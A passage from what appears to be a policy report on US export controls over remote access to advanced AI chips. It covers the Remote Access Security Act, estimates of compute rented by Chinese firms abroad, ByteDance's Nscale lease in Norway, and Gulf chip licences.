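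BIS made a concession for data centres already in operation. Until it said otherwise, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item while knowing that its export was unlawful, so without the concession, an operator that had received chips during the confusion might have had to switch them off. But Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. BIS also did not make clear whether an operator's choice of customers affected whether it qualified.

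### The Remote Access Security Act

Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to settle the matter by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access but would not itself require anyone to obtain a licence. BIS would have to write rules on which items and customers need a licence and how it would judge applications.

Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, sponsored the bill, H.R. 2683, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In the Senate, Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back a companion bill, S. 3519, which went to the Banking Committee. According to Latham & Watkins, McCormick said at the time that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. Opponents of the November 2026 rule may well quote this remark.

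The two texts differ a great deal in scope, as Latham & Watkins and IAPS describe them:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Access through any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | Infrastructure as a service only, as NIST defines it |
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction, including goods not on the control list | Items on the control list |
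| Persons | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered there, and persons under their jurisdiction; also Hong Kong and Macau |
| Uses | Those that the Commerce Secretary finds could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Includes training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights |

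Under the House text, BIS could in principle regulate a British engineer who uses American chip-design software on a distant server. The main safeguard is that the Commerce Secretary must find a serious risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie takes this as a sign that BIS might not regulate some cloud services. Crowell & Moring warns in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) of disruption for cloud companies, which built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

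The Senate text is safer for ordinary software companies, but it also has gaps. To close the gap for managed platforms, IAPS proposes wording that covers any managed service on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" would extend coverage to running a model as well as training one. IAPS would keep the Senate's narrower list of items.

The Senate's definition of persons could also cause problems. As IAPS summarises it, the definition refers to where an entity is located or headquartered but, unlike BIS's chip rules, does not mention its ultimate parent. Chinese groups often rent through subsidiaries, and a Singapore subsidiary with its own management might argue that it is headquartered in Singapore. The Senate would do better to use BIS's existing wording.

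In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told the US company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer two of its AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and referred to sending or taking the models out of the country. IAPS points out that someone who types requests into a chatbot from abroad never receives the model, so it is unclear whether the letter covered such use. Anthropic shut off access in the application itself, which suggests it thought the letter did. Rented chips raise the same legal question, which the House text would resolve in BIS's favour.

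By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed either version. Freshfields had suggested in July that Congress might attach the Remote Access Security Act to the defence bill it passes every year. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg) that negotiators had agreed to include three other measures on chips. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, but part of it may survive through one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act. That measure contains provisions, which McCormick supports, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

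Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so it was hard to tell how strict those provisions would be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised draft that would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

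The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed with 369 votes, will expire if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and take it through both chambers again. An earlier version expired this way after the House passed it in September 2024 and the Senate did not act on it. Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House took another nine months to pass it.

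Democrats will control both chambers from January. The change of majority is unlikely to end the push for legislation, because two of the four senators behind S. 3519 are Democrats and few House members voted against the House bill. Until Congress acts, through this bill or the defence bill, BIS can control rented chips only through its existing powers over exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

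## How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and where

In 2026 Chinese companies rented roughly one million H100-equivalents of computing power outside mainland China. By the latest estimates, that was between a fifth and a quarter of all the AI compute they could use. Most of it was in Southeast Asia, especially in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore. These figures are from before the November 2026 rule took effect.

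Nobody outside the industry has a count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

### The estimates and how they work

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in the newsletter The Substrate, calculated an upper and a lower limit on this amount. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that US frontier labs use left 11 million, and after examining the smaller buyers more closely, King lowered the figure to about 9 million. That is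 all the compute on the world's rental market, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies actually rent.

The lower limit, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. Renting that much would add about 60% to the advanced compute China otherwise has, according to IAPS.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a median estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents for the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value from the range for each uncertain quantity and added the values up. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Other ranges covered Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia,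 and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The median is less precise than it looks, because the author had to guess the multiplier that allows for undiscovered rentals.

Adding chips that China had made, imported or smuggled gave a total of about 2.8 million. The next day, ChinaTalk's second article called *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checked this total from the demand side. Its author estimated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If deployed chips work 55% of the time, those services need about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, a figure scaled up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The author then assumed that only 20% of China's whole stock is working at any moment:

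(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two totals match almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation because changing the 20% to 10% would give 5.6 million, and changing it to 30% would give 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 431,000 already includes them. Dividing only the chips at work by 20% would give about 1.4 million. Even a correct total would not show how many of the chips were rented.

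The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which drew on the South China Morning Post. China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, and the rented share would rise from 22% to 32%. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives the rise as from about a quarter to a third. The think tank made this projection before the November 2026 rule, so the 2027 figure assumes that Chinese companies could keep renting.

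ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a model published in late November, estimates that rentals make up about a fifth of China's compute. It puts the share at about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, among clusters with more than 2,000 chips, its threshold for training the most advanced models.

| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | China's total, including rentals | Rented share |
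|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 | About 1.8 million* | 38%* |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million, in large clusters | About 6 million* | 20% |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

*Calculated from the published percentages. The 6 million assumes that nearly all rented chips are in large clusters.

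### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for 2026 differ more on China's total computing power than on the amount it rents. Between April and November, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the rented amount, but the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth because its estimate of the total roughly doubled. The percentage also depends on whether rentals are compared with a country's own stock or with the combined total. Rentals that add 60% to a country's own stock make up 38% of the combined total.

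Some figures also include chips that are not yet running. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company, planned to install about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware for ByteDance in Malaysia when it had only about $100 million worth in operation. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent had a five-year lease with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, which Oracle cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns. If those were Blackwell chips, they would have equalled about 250,000 H100s, or a quarter of all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad by some estimates.

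Long contracts make it harder to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An analyst who counts a lease at signing will get a higher figure than one who waits until the chips are working.

Analysts often don't know who the customer is, either. Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that cloud companies rent out part of what they own, so ownership does not show who uses the chips. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one unnamed technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance. The guess is reasonable, but several hundred thousand H100-equivalents in the estimates may depend on guesses like it.

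Forecasts are even less certain. The Institute for Progress expected rented compute to nearly triple by the end of 2027, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. These forecasts are not directly comparable, because SemiAnalysis measured electrical power and newer chips do more computing per watt.

### Where the chips are

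ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual data centres to locate the rented chips. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two are DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centres, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. From January to October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than King's estimate of 670,000 for all Chinese rentals, which suggests that the estimate was too low by the autumn if the tenants are Chinese.

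Reports of individual deals are more specific about chips and customers but cover much less computing power. In the table below, each Blackwell B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the ratio that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch.

| Host country | Customer and operator | Chips | H100-equivalents | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance, from Aolani Cloud | H100s, number not reported | Unknown | Leased since February 2025 |
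| Malaysia | ByteDance, from Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 Blackwells in 500 racks | 90,000 | Planned by spring 2026; financing in doubt since November |
| Indonesia | ByteDance, operator not named | Over 7,000 B200s | Over 17,500 | Under consideration in spring 2026 |
| Japan | Tencent, from a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | $1.2 billion deal, December 2025 |
| Thailand | Moonshot, operator not named | Blackwells, number not reported | Unknown | White House allegation, 2026 |

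Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* summarises the Wall Street Journal reporting behind the Malaysian and Indonesian figures. The plan for the 36,000 chips may fall through. Banks began to reconsider their financing after the November 2026 rule, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Indonesia has also hosted chips for INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company. The Japanese deal, which the Carnegie Endowment describes, appears to be the one that gave Tencent access to Datasection's chips near Osaka.

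The deals with known chip numbers total about 145,000 H100-equivalents, and some of those chips were only planned. Estimates near one million therefore depend mainly on the large Johor sites, whose tenants are hard to identify even though the buildings are easy to see.

Singapore's role is less clear. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours writes in *China's AI runs on American chips* that most rented compute is in Southeast Asia, "mostly Malaysia and Singapore". However, none of the deals with a published chip count is in Singapore. The city appears more often as the base of the companies involved, such as Aolani or the ByteDance subsidiary that rented chips in Norway.

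Europe accounts for a tiny share of the documented computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway equal about 5,800 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what Johor and Batam added in ten months. Moonshot, a Chinese AI start-up, has also discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The Gulf has large stocks of advanced chips, but nearly all the capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor and Batam.

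The public evidence shows that most of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia. Researchers could be missing some elsewhere. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part of the market, and small leases attract less attention than a giant campus in Johor. But it would take about 120 leases the size of ByteDance's in Norway to match those ten months of growth in Johor and Batam.

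Data centres in the region also depend on Chinese technology groups, which have been their biggest clients, Tom's Hardware reports, citing the Financial Times. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners worldwide that, under new contracts, at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. One Singapore-based group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

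### Rental compared with smuggling

Some reports combine smuggled and rented chips because both give Chinese companies access to hardware they could not buy openly. Smuggling brings chips into China in violation of US export controls, whereas rented chips stay abroad, and renting them was usually legal before November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes rented compute outside China. Epoch reached it in two ways:

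- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected, assuming that about a quarter comes to light. This gave about 530,000.
- It multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave about 700,000.

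The combined estimate is similar in size to King's figure for rentals and about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's. The Institute for Progress also estimates similar amounts for the two, with nearly a quarter of China's compute rented and another fifth smuggled, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Controls on rental would therefore leave a large supply of smuggled chips untouched, although rented chips are probably more useful for training because they tend to be in larger clusters and Nvidia will not service smuggled ones.

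Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how estimates of rented and smuggled chips can overlap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s in computing power, as possibly smuggled. Megaspeed could legally have rented the other 86,000 to Chinese customers. If one analyst counts all the imports as rental capacity and another counts the missing chips as smuggled, the missing chips appear in both totals. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation, and on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

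### Which Chinese models used rented chips

Evidence about particular models is weaker than the evidence that Chinese companies rent a lot of compute, because a lease does not show what the customer did with the chips. ByteDance planned to use the Aolani cluster for research outside China and to serve its customers abroad, according to The Decoder, and Moonshot wanted the European chips to run finished models.

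Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the Carnegie Endowment reports. Statements by company executives after the November 2026 rule are consistent with this. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on its own chips. These statements show that the companies depended on foreign compute, but not which data centre they used for each model.

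*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand, and that China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) cites a person familiar with the company, who said that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Moonshot very probably relied on rented chips, but the claim about Thailand still rests on the US government's word.

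Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November 2026 that six leading models from four companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group) bear signs of Blackwell chips. Because Nvidia could not legally sell Blackwells to China, the companies must have either rented them or used smuggled ones. The finding does not show which, since China also has several large clusters of smuggled hardware.

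In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and take it home. 80,000 Hours does not name their company or the model.

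## Europe: how ByteDance rented restricted chips in Norway

In 2025 ByteDance rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Glomfjord, a village in northern Norway, through a subsidiary in Singapore. The lease is far smaller than what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, but it is the best-documented case in Europe because the chips' owner, the British neocloud Nscale, had to file its loan agreements when it later applied to sell shares in New York. The lease began under the law in force before 19 November 2026, which generally required no US licence for such rentals.

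### The companies and the money

Nscale grew out of an Australian company, Arkon Energy, and took its present name in May 2024. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its headquarters are in London and its current parent company is English. It also has a Norwegian subsidiary, Nscale Glomfjord, which gives a business address in the village of Glomfjord in its annual accounts, *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2024* (2025).

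| Company | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Designed the chips; later invested in Nscale |
| Nscale | Britain, with a Norwegian subsidiary | Bought the chips, runs the data centre and rents out the computing power |
| Macquarie | Australia | Lent money for the purchase |
| Spring (SG) Pte Ltd | Singapore | Rented the chips |
| ByteDance | China | Owns Spring |

Tom's Hardware reports that Macquarie, an investment bank, agreed to lend $105 million and that Nscale added $35 million in equity. If all $140 million went to the ByteDance cluster, it would come to about $61,000 per chip, a plausible price for B200s with their servers and networking. Some of the money may have paid for other equipment.

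Spring accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, or 73%. Most of Spring's $24 million must have come in the second half, because Nscale's revenue from all customers was only $10.4 million in the first half, according to Rijo's figures. So $24 million probably understates what a full year of the lease is worth.

The contract mattered more to Nscale than these sums suggest. A start-up with few customers struggles to borrow, and a lease to a company as large as ByteDance gives a lender some assurance of repayment. A month after Nscale drew the first part of the loan, it closed a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia in which Nvidia committed more than $660 million. Nscale now expects Spring's share of its revenue to fall below 20%.

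### How the lease came to light

Nscale's dealings with ByteDance were public long before the share offering. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported on an offering document in which Nscale sought about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) says customers such as ByteDance would rent the chips to train and run their AI models.

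According to DatacenterDynamics, the document described a possible $2 billion contract for 27,000 of Nvidia's GB200s in Norway and a smaller project for ByteDance that had already begun. ByteDance confirmed talks between the companies but said the $2 billion figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation". The lease at Glomfjord covers less than a tenth as many chips, which supports ByteDance's account, at least for 2025.

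The prospectus that Nscale filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 18 September 2026 did not name ByteDance or Spring. The Financial Times found Spring in a supporting document, the loan agreement with Macquarie, and Norwegian readers learned of the lease a few days later from reports such as *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026). American securities law therefore revealed more about this rental than any export control had. A neocloud that stays private, or lists somewhere with lighter disclosure rules, might never have to publish such an agreement.

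### What the lender demanded

Macquarie knew who owned Spring and set conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, these required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break US export controls. A third party also carried out due diligence on ByteDance and Spring.

These are the only checks on use that reporters have described in this case, and they came from a private contract. As the lender, Macquarie had reason to want them, because it might not get its money back if the US government penalised Nscale or cut off its chip supply. But the conditions covered breaches of the law as it then stood, and training a commercial model was lawful. ByteDance could have used all 2,304 chips to train a better video generator without giving Nscale anything to report.

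### Why US law did not stop the deal

The first chance to intervene under US law came when Nscale bought the chips. The B200 is powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a, so the seller had to consider where the chips were going and who would receive them.

Shipping the chips to Norway did not in itself require a licence. Under the October 2023 rules, a seller needed a licence for chips bound for Macau or for a country in BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4, which reflect concerns about national security and missile technology respectively, include the Gulf states and much of Central Asia. BIS exempted countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, its groups of allies and close partners. Norway, Iceland, Britain and almost every EU member are in A:5.

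BIS had extended the licence requirement beyond China in 2023 mainly to stop buyers in other countries from sending chips on to China. Norway was an unlikely route for smugglers because it has its own export licensing and cooperates with the United States. That is a sensible reason to allow shipments to Norway, but it does not affect who will use the chips remotely. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, offered easier terms to 18 close partners, including Norway but not Iceland.

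Nscale was also allowed to buy the chips, since neither it nor its parent was a restricted company. If Spring had bought them itself, the seller would have needed a licence, because Spring's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

Nscale had already begun work for ByteDance by April 2025, and it bought chips with a loan whose terms named Spring as a significant customer. The loan may be the weakest point in Nscale's position, because renting out chips bought for one Chinese tenant carried more legal risk than an ordinary rental. Still, the Financial Times described the deal as legal, and no US authority is known to have accused Nscale of a violation.

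Once the chips were running, only the narrower controls on weapons and military intelligence still applied, and there is no public evidence that Spring trained models for either purpose.

Nscale has historically faced looser export rules than American cloud providers, according to Boursorama's summary of a later Financial Times report. The difference was small for rentals, because American providers could also rent to Chinese customers and the main extra restrictions they faced were those on US persons.

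### What European and Singaporean law controls

The host country had the most direct power over the data centre. But European export laws, like the American ones before November 2026, mainly regulate things that cross a border.

#### The EU

The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export the items listed in its Annex I from the EU. Norway is outside the EU, but its list of dual-use goods follows Annex I, so the annex is also relevant to Glomfjord.

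The annex has long covered powerful computers under entry 4A003, which measures them differently from BIS. It counts calculations on 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientists use in simulations, and sets a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops". Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at about 296 teraflops for such work. The usual weight for processors of this type is 0.3, so:

296 × 0.3 ≈ 89 weighted teraflops

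The server is therefore probably a controlled item. A server with eight of the newer B300s, which are better at AI, reaches only about 10 teraflops at 64 bits, far below the limit, because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit performance to make room for shorter number formats. 64-bit performance matters more for nuclear simulations than for language models. In November 2025, further EU control-list entries took effect for some advanced computing circuits and assemblies, and an exporter of AI servers would have to check those too.

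Even a controlled server is easy to export to Norway. A general authorisation called EU001 lets companies send most Annex I items to Norway, Iceland, Britain and a few other partners without applying for an individual licence. Sending the same server from Frankfurt to Shanghai would require an individual licence.

None of this applies if the server stays where it is and the customer logs in. The regulation's definition of "export" also covers sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, and making them available electronically to people outside it. "Technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as design files or technical instructions. A customer who rents computing power receives the results of its own programs, so the rental is very probably not an export unless the provider also passes on controlled software or information.

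The rules on technical assistance come closer to covering rented computing. They apply to support with repairs, development, manufacture, testing and maintenance, and to "any other technical service". A lawyer could argue that running a cluster of controlled servers for a foreign customer is a technical service. But the provider needs a licence only if the authorities have told it that the items are or may be intended for certain dangerous uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. If the provider learns of such a use on its own, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Ordinary commercial AI work does not meet these conditions.

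A member state may add its own controls on items outside Annex I for public security reasons, as the Netherlands has done for some chipmaking machines. This power also concerns exports, so the EU had to use sanctions to stop rentals to Russian companies.

#### Norway

The Norwegian authorities could have intervened at the data centre, since the building, the chips and the local subsidiary were all in their jurisdiction. Export law does not restrict imports, and the servers never left Norway after they arrived. Since 2025, Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority, but they do not need approval for each customer.

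Norway may have more room to act than EU members. Its Export Control Act of 1987 lets the government require licences for services, as well as goods and technology, that could contribute to another country's military capability. The government would have to explain how a lease to a social media company could do that. This would be easier for training runs above a certain size than for every rental to a Chinese customer.

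#### Britain

Although Nscale is a British company, British law did not require it to get permission to rent servers in Norway to a Singaporean customer. The Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU cover goods leaving the country, electronic transfers of controlled software and technology, and technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction. They also cover people in Britain who arrange deals between two foreign countries, but for dual-use goods this is largely limited to weapons-related cases. The chips probably went directly from the supplier to Norway, in which case they were not exported from Britain.

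A new British rule on British providers could have covered Nscale's business in Glomfjord, as well as its data centres in Iceland and Indonesia.

#### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, goods in transit, brokering and electronic transfers of controlled technology. Spring rented computing power in Norway, and no chips had to pass through Singapore. To control the rental, Singapore would have had to regulate what its companies buy abroad, which few export-control systems do.

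### Nscale's other Chinese customers

Nscale also had Chinese business outside Glomfjord. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had agreements worth an estimated $3 billion to supply Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts of capacity (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*). ByteDance uses Nscale's data centres in Iceland as well as Norway. Tencent has agreed to lease capacity in an Indonesian data centre that Nscale expects to complete in early 2027. Nscale has also held talks with Alibaba.

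The Tencent contract gives access to around 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, more than two and a half times as many as in Glomfjord. Boursorama reports that this is nearly half of the site's initial 24-megawatt capacity, so Tencent would have about 12 megawatts.

How much ByteDance uses in Iceland is less clear. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists a site at Keflavik with about 4,600 chips and 15 megawatts planned from 2026, but does not name the customer. If ByteDance rented the whole site, Keflavik and Tencent's share in Indonesia would total about 27 megawatts, and the chips in Glomfjord would bring that close to the reported 30. However, Nscale has not confirmed that ByteDance is the only tenant at Keflavik.

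A Norwegian ban on such rentals would not affect the contracts in Iceland and Indonesia, and ByteDance could ask Nscale to move its work from Glomfjord to one of those countries. Before November 2026, sellers could ship chips to Indonesia without a US licence, as they could to Norway, although Indonesia is not in BIS's group of close allies. Chinese customers therefore did not need Europe to avoid the destination-based controls. ByteDance probably used Glomfjord more because it had cheap power and an available provider than because of its legal status.

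### Moonshot's search for European chips

Moonshot, another Chinese company, also tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centres during 2026, according to four unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. One mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more processors, at least three times the size of ByteDance's in Glomfjord. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that two sources said the company mainly wanted to run its models for users, while a third knew of interest in training clusters as well. No source said Moonshot had closed a deal.

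One source said Moonshot would have had to pay between 30% and 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted the extra money as protection in case the United States later banned remote access. They evidently believed the rentals were legal but might not stay so, much as Macquarie had with Nscale. Moonshot kept negotiating even after the White House accused it in July of using similar chips in Thailand.

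Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* notes that Moonshot had little time because Nvidia had reportedly capped cloud companies' Chinese business. Nscale would have struggled to meet such a cap in 2025, when nearly three-quarters of its revenue came from Spring. By late 2026, with Microsoft and Anthropic as customers, it could do so much more easily.

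### Since the November 2026 rule

The lease in Glomfjord was apparently still running when the new US rule took effect. The Financial Times wrote on 1 December that ByteDance already uses Nscale's data centres in Norway and Iceland, and did not report that either arrangement had ended. The Norwegian cluster has roughly seven times the computing power at which the new licence requirement begins, so the rule covers it. Companies have 90 days to license existing services, which gives Nscale until about 17 February 2027. It is not publicly known whether Nscale has applied.

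Nscale will probably need a licence before Tencent can start using the chips in Indonesia. The data centre there is not yet finished, so Nscale has no existing service to continue during the 90 days.

European operators and governments have said little in public about the rule. The trade publication Digi warned two days before it took effect that it could hit Norwegian data centres. *Nye amerikanske KI-restriksjoner kan ramme norske datasentre* (Valle, 2026) gives the example of Bitdeer, which owns a data centre in Tydal and a cryptocurrency site in Elnesvågen. But the business most obviously at risk is Bitdeer's planned data centre in Malaysia, whose largest customer would probably be Tencent. No European government is known to have told operators to stop serving Chinese customers, or to have formally objected to the American licence requirement.

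Nscale has strong commercial reasons to comply, whatever European governments decide. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) says that the company reported $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts in an amended prospectus of 12 November. The $3 billion of Chinese business is equivalent to less than 3% of that total. Nscale also depends on Nvidia, which supplies the chips it needs to fulfil its other contracts and has committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September. Nscale warned investors that Nvidia does not have to give it priority when allocating chips.

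## The Gulf: chip licences with conditions on who may use the chips

Nscale could bring restricted Nvidia chips into Norway without asking the US government, but since November 2023 suppliers have generally needed a US licence to ship the same chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. At that time the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in BIS's Country Group D:4 and not in A:5, the group of close partners that includes Norway. BIS could therefore refuse a shipment, or allow it on conditions about who would use the chips, how the buyer would guard them and what the buyer would report.

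The requirement does not extend to chips shipped to Gulf companies abroad. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI firm, plans to install 3,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Switzerland, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Switzerland is also in A:5, so the supplier needs a destination-based licence only if it sends the chips to Aleria in Abu Dhabi.

### The first licences for the UAE

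G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, had to loosen its links with China before it could work closely with American companies. Its promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

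These promises covered what G42 bought and owned, but not who could rent its computing power, since a data centre without Huawei parts can still serve a customer in Beijing.

In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI, and the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster's capacity would equal that of all the data centres now in the Middle East, according to an estimate by the property firm JLL cited by the business news outlet EnterpriseAM.

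BIS licensed American companies first. By early November 2025 it had approved chips for Microsoft and Oracle projects in the UAE, and Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". Those approvals did not cover Emirati companies. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and its Saudi rival, Humain, to each buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, like a B200, each company could receive about 87,500 H100-equivalents. Johor and Batam added eight times that amount in the first ten months of 2026.

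Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. People familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg that these include terms against diverting sensitive technology to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the conditions on the chips. G42 has its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes it as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, but does not explain what the system requires of G42's customers.

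BIS could legally restrict remote customers, because even under its 2009 opinion, owners had to follow any limits on remote use that came with their hardware. For example, a chip licence could have banned the owner from serving restricted companies.

### The July 2026 rule

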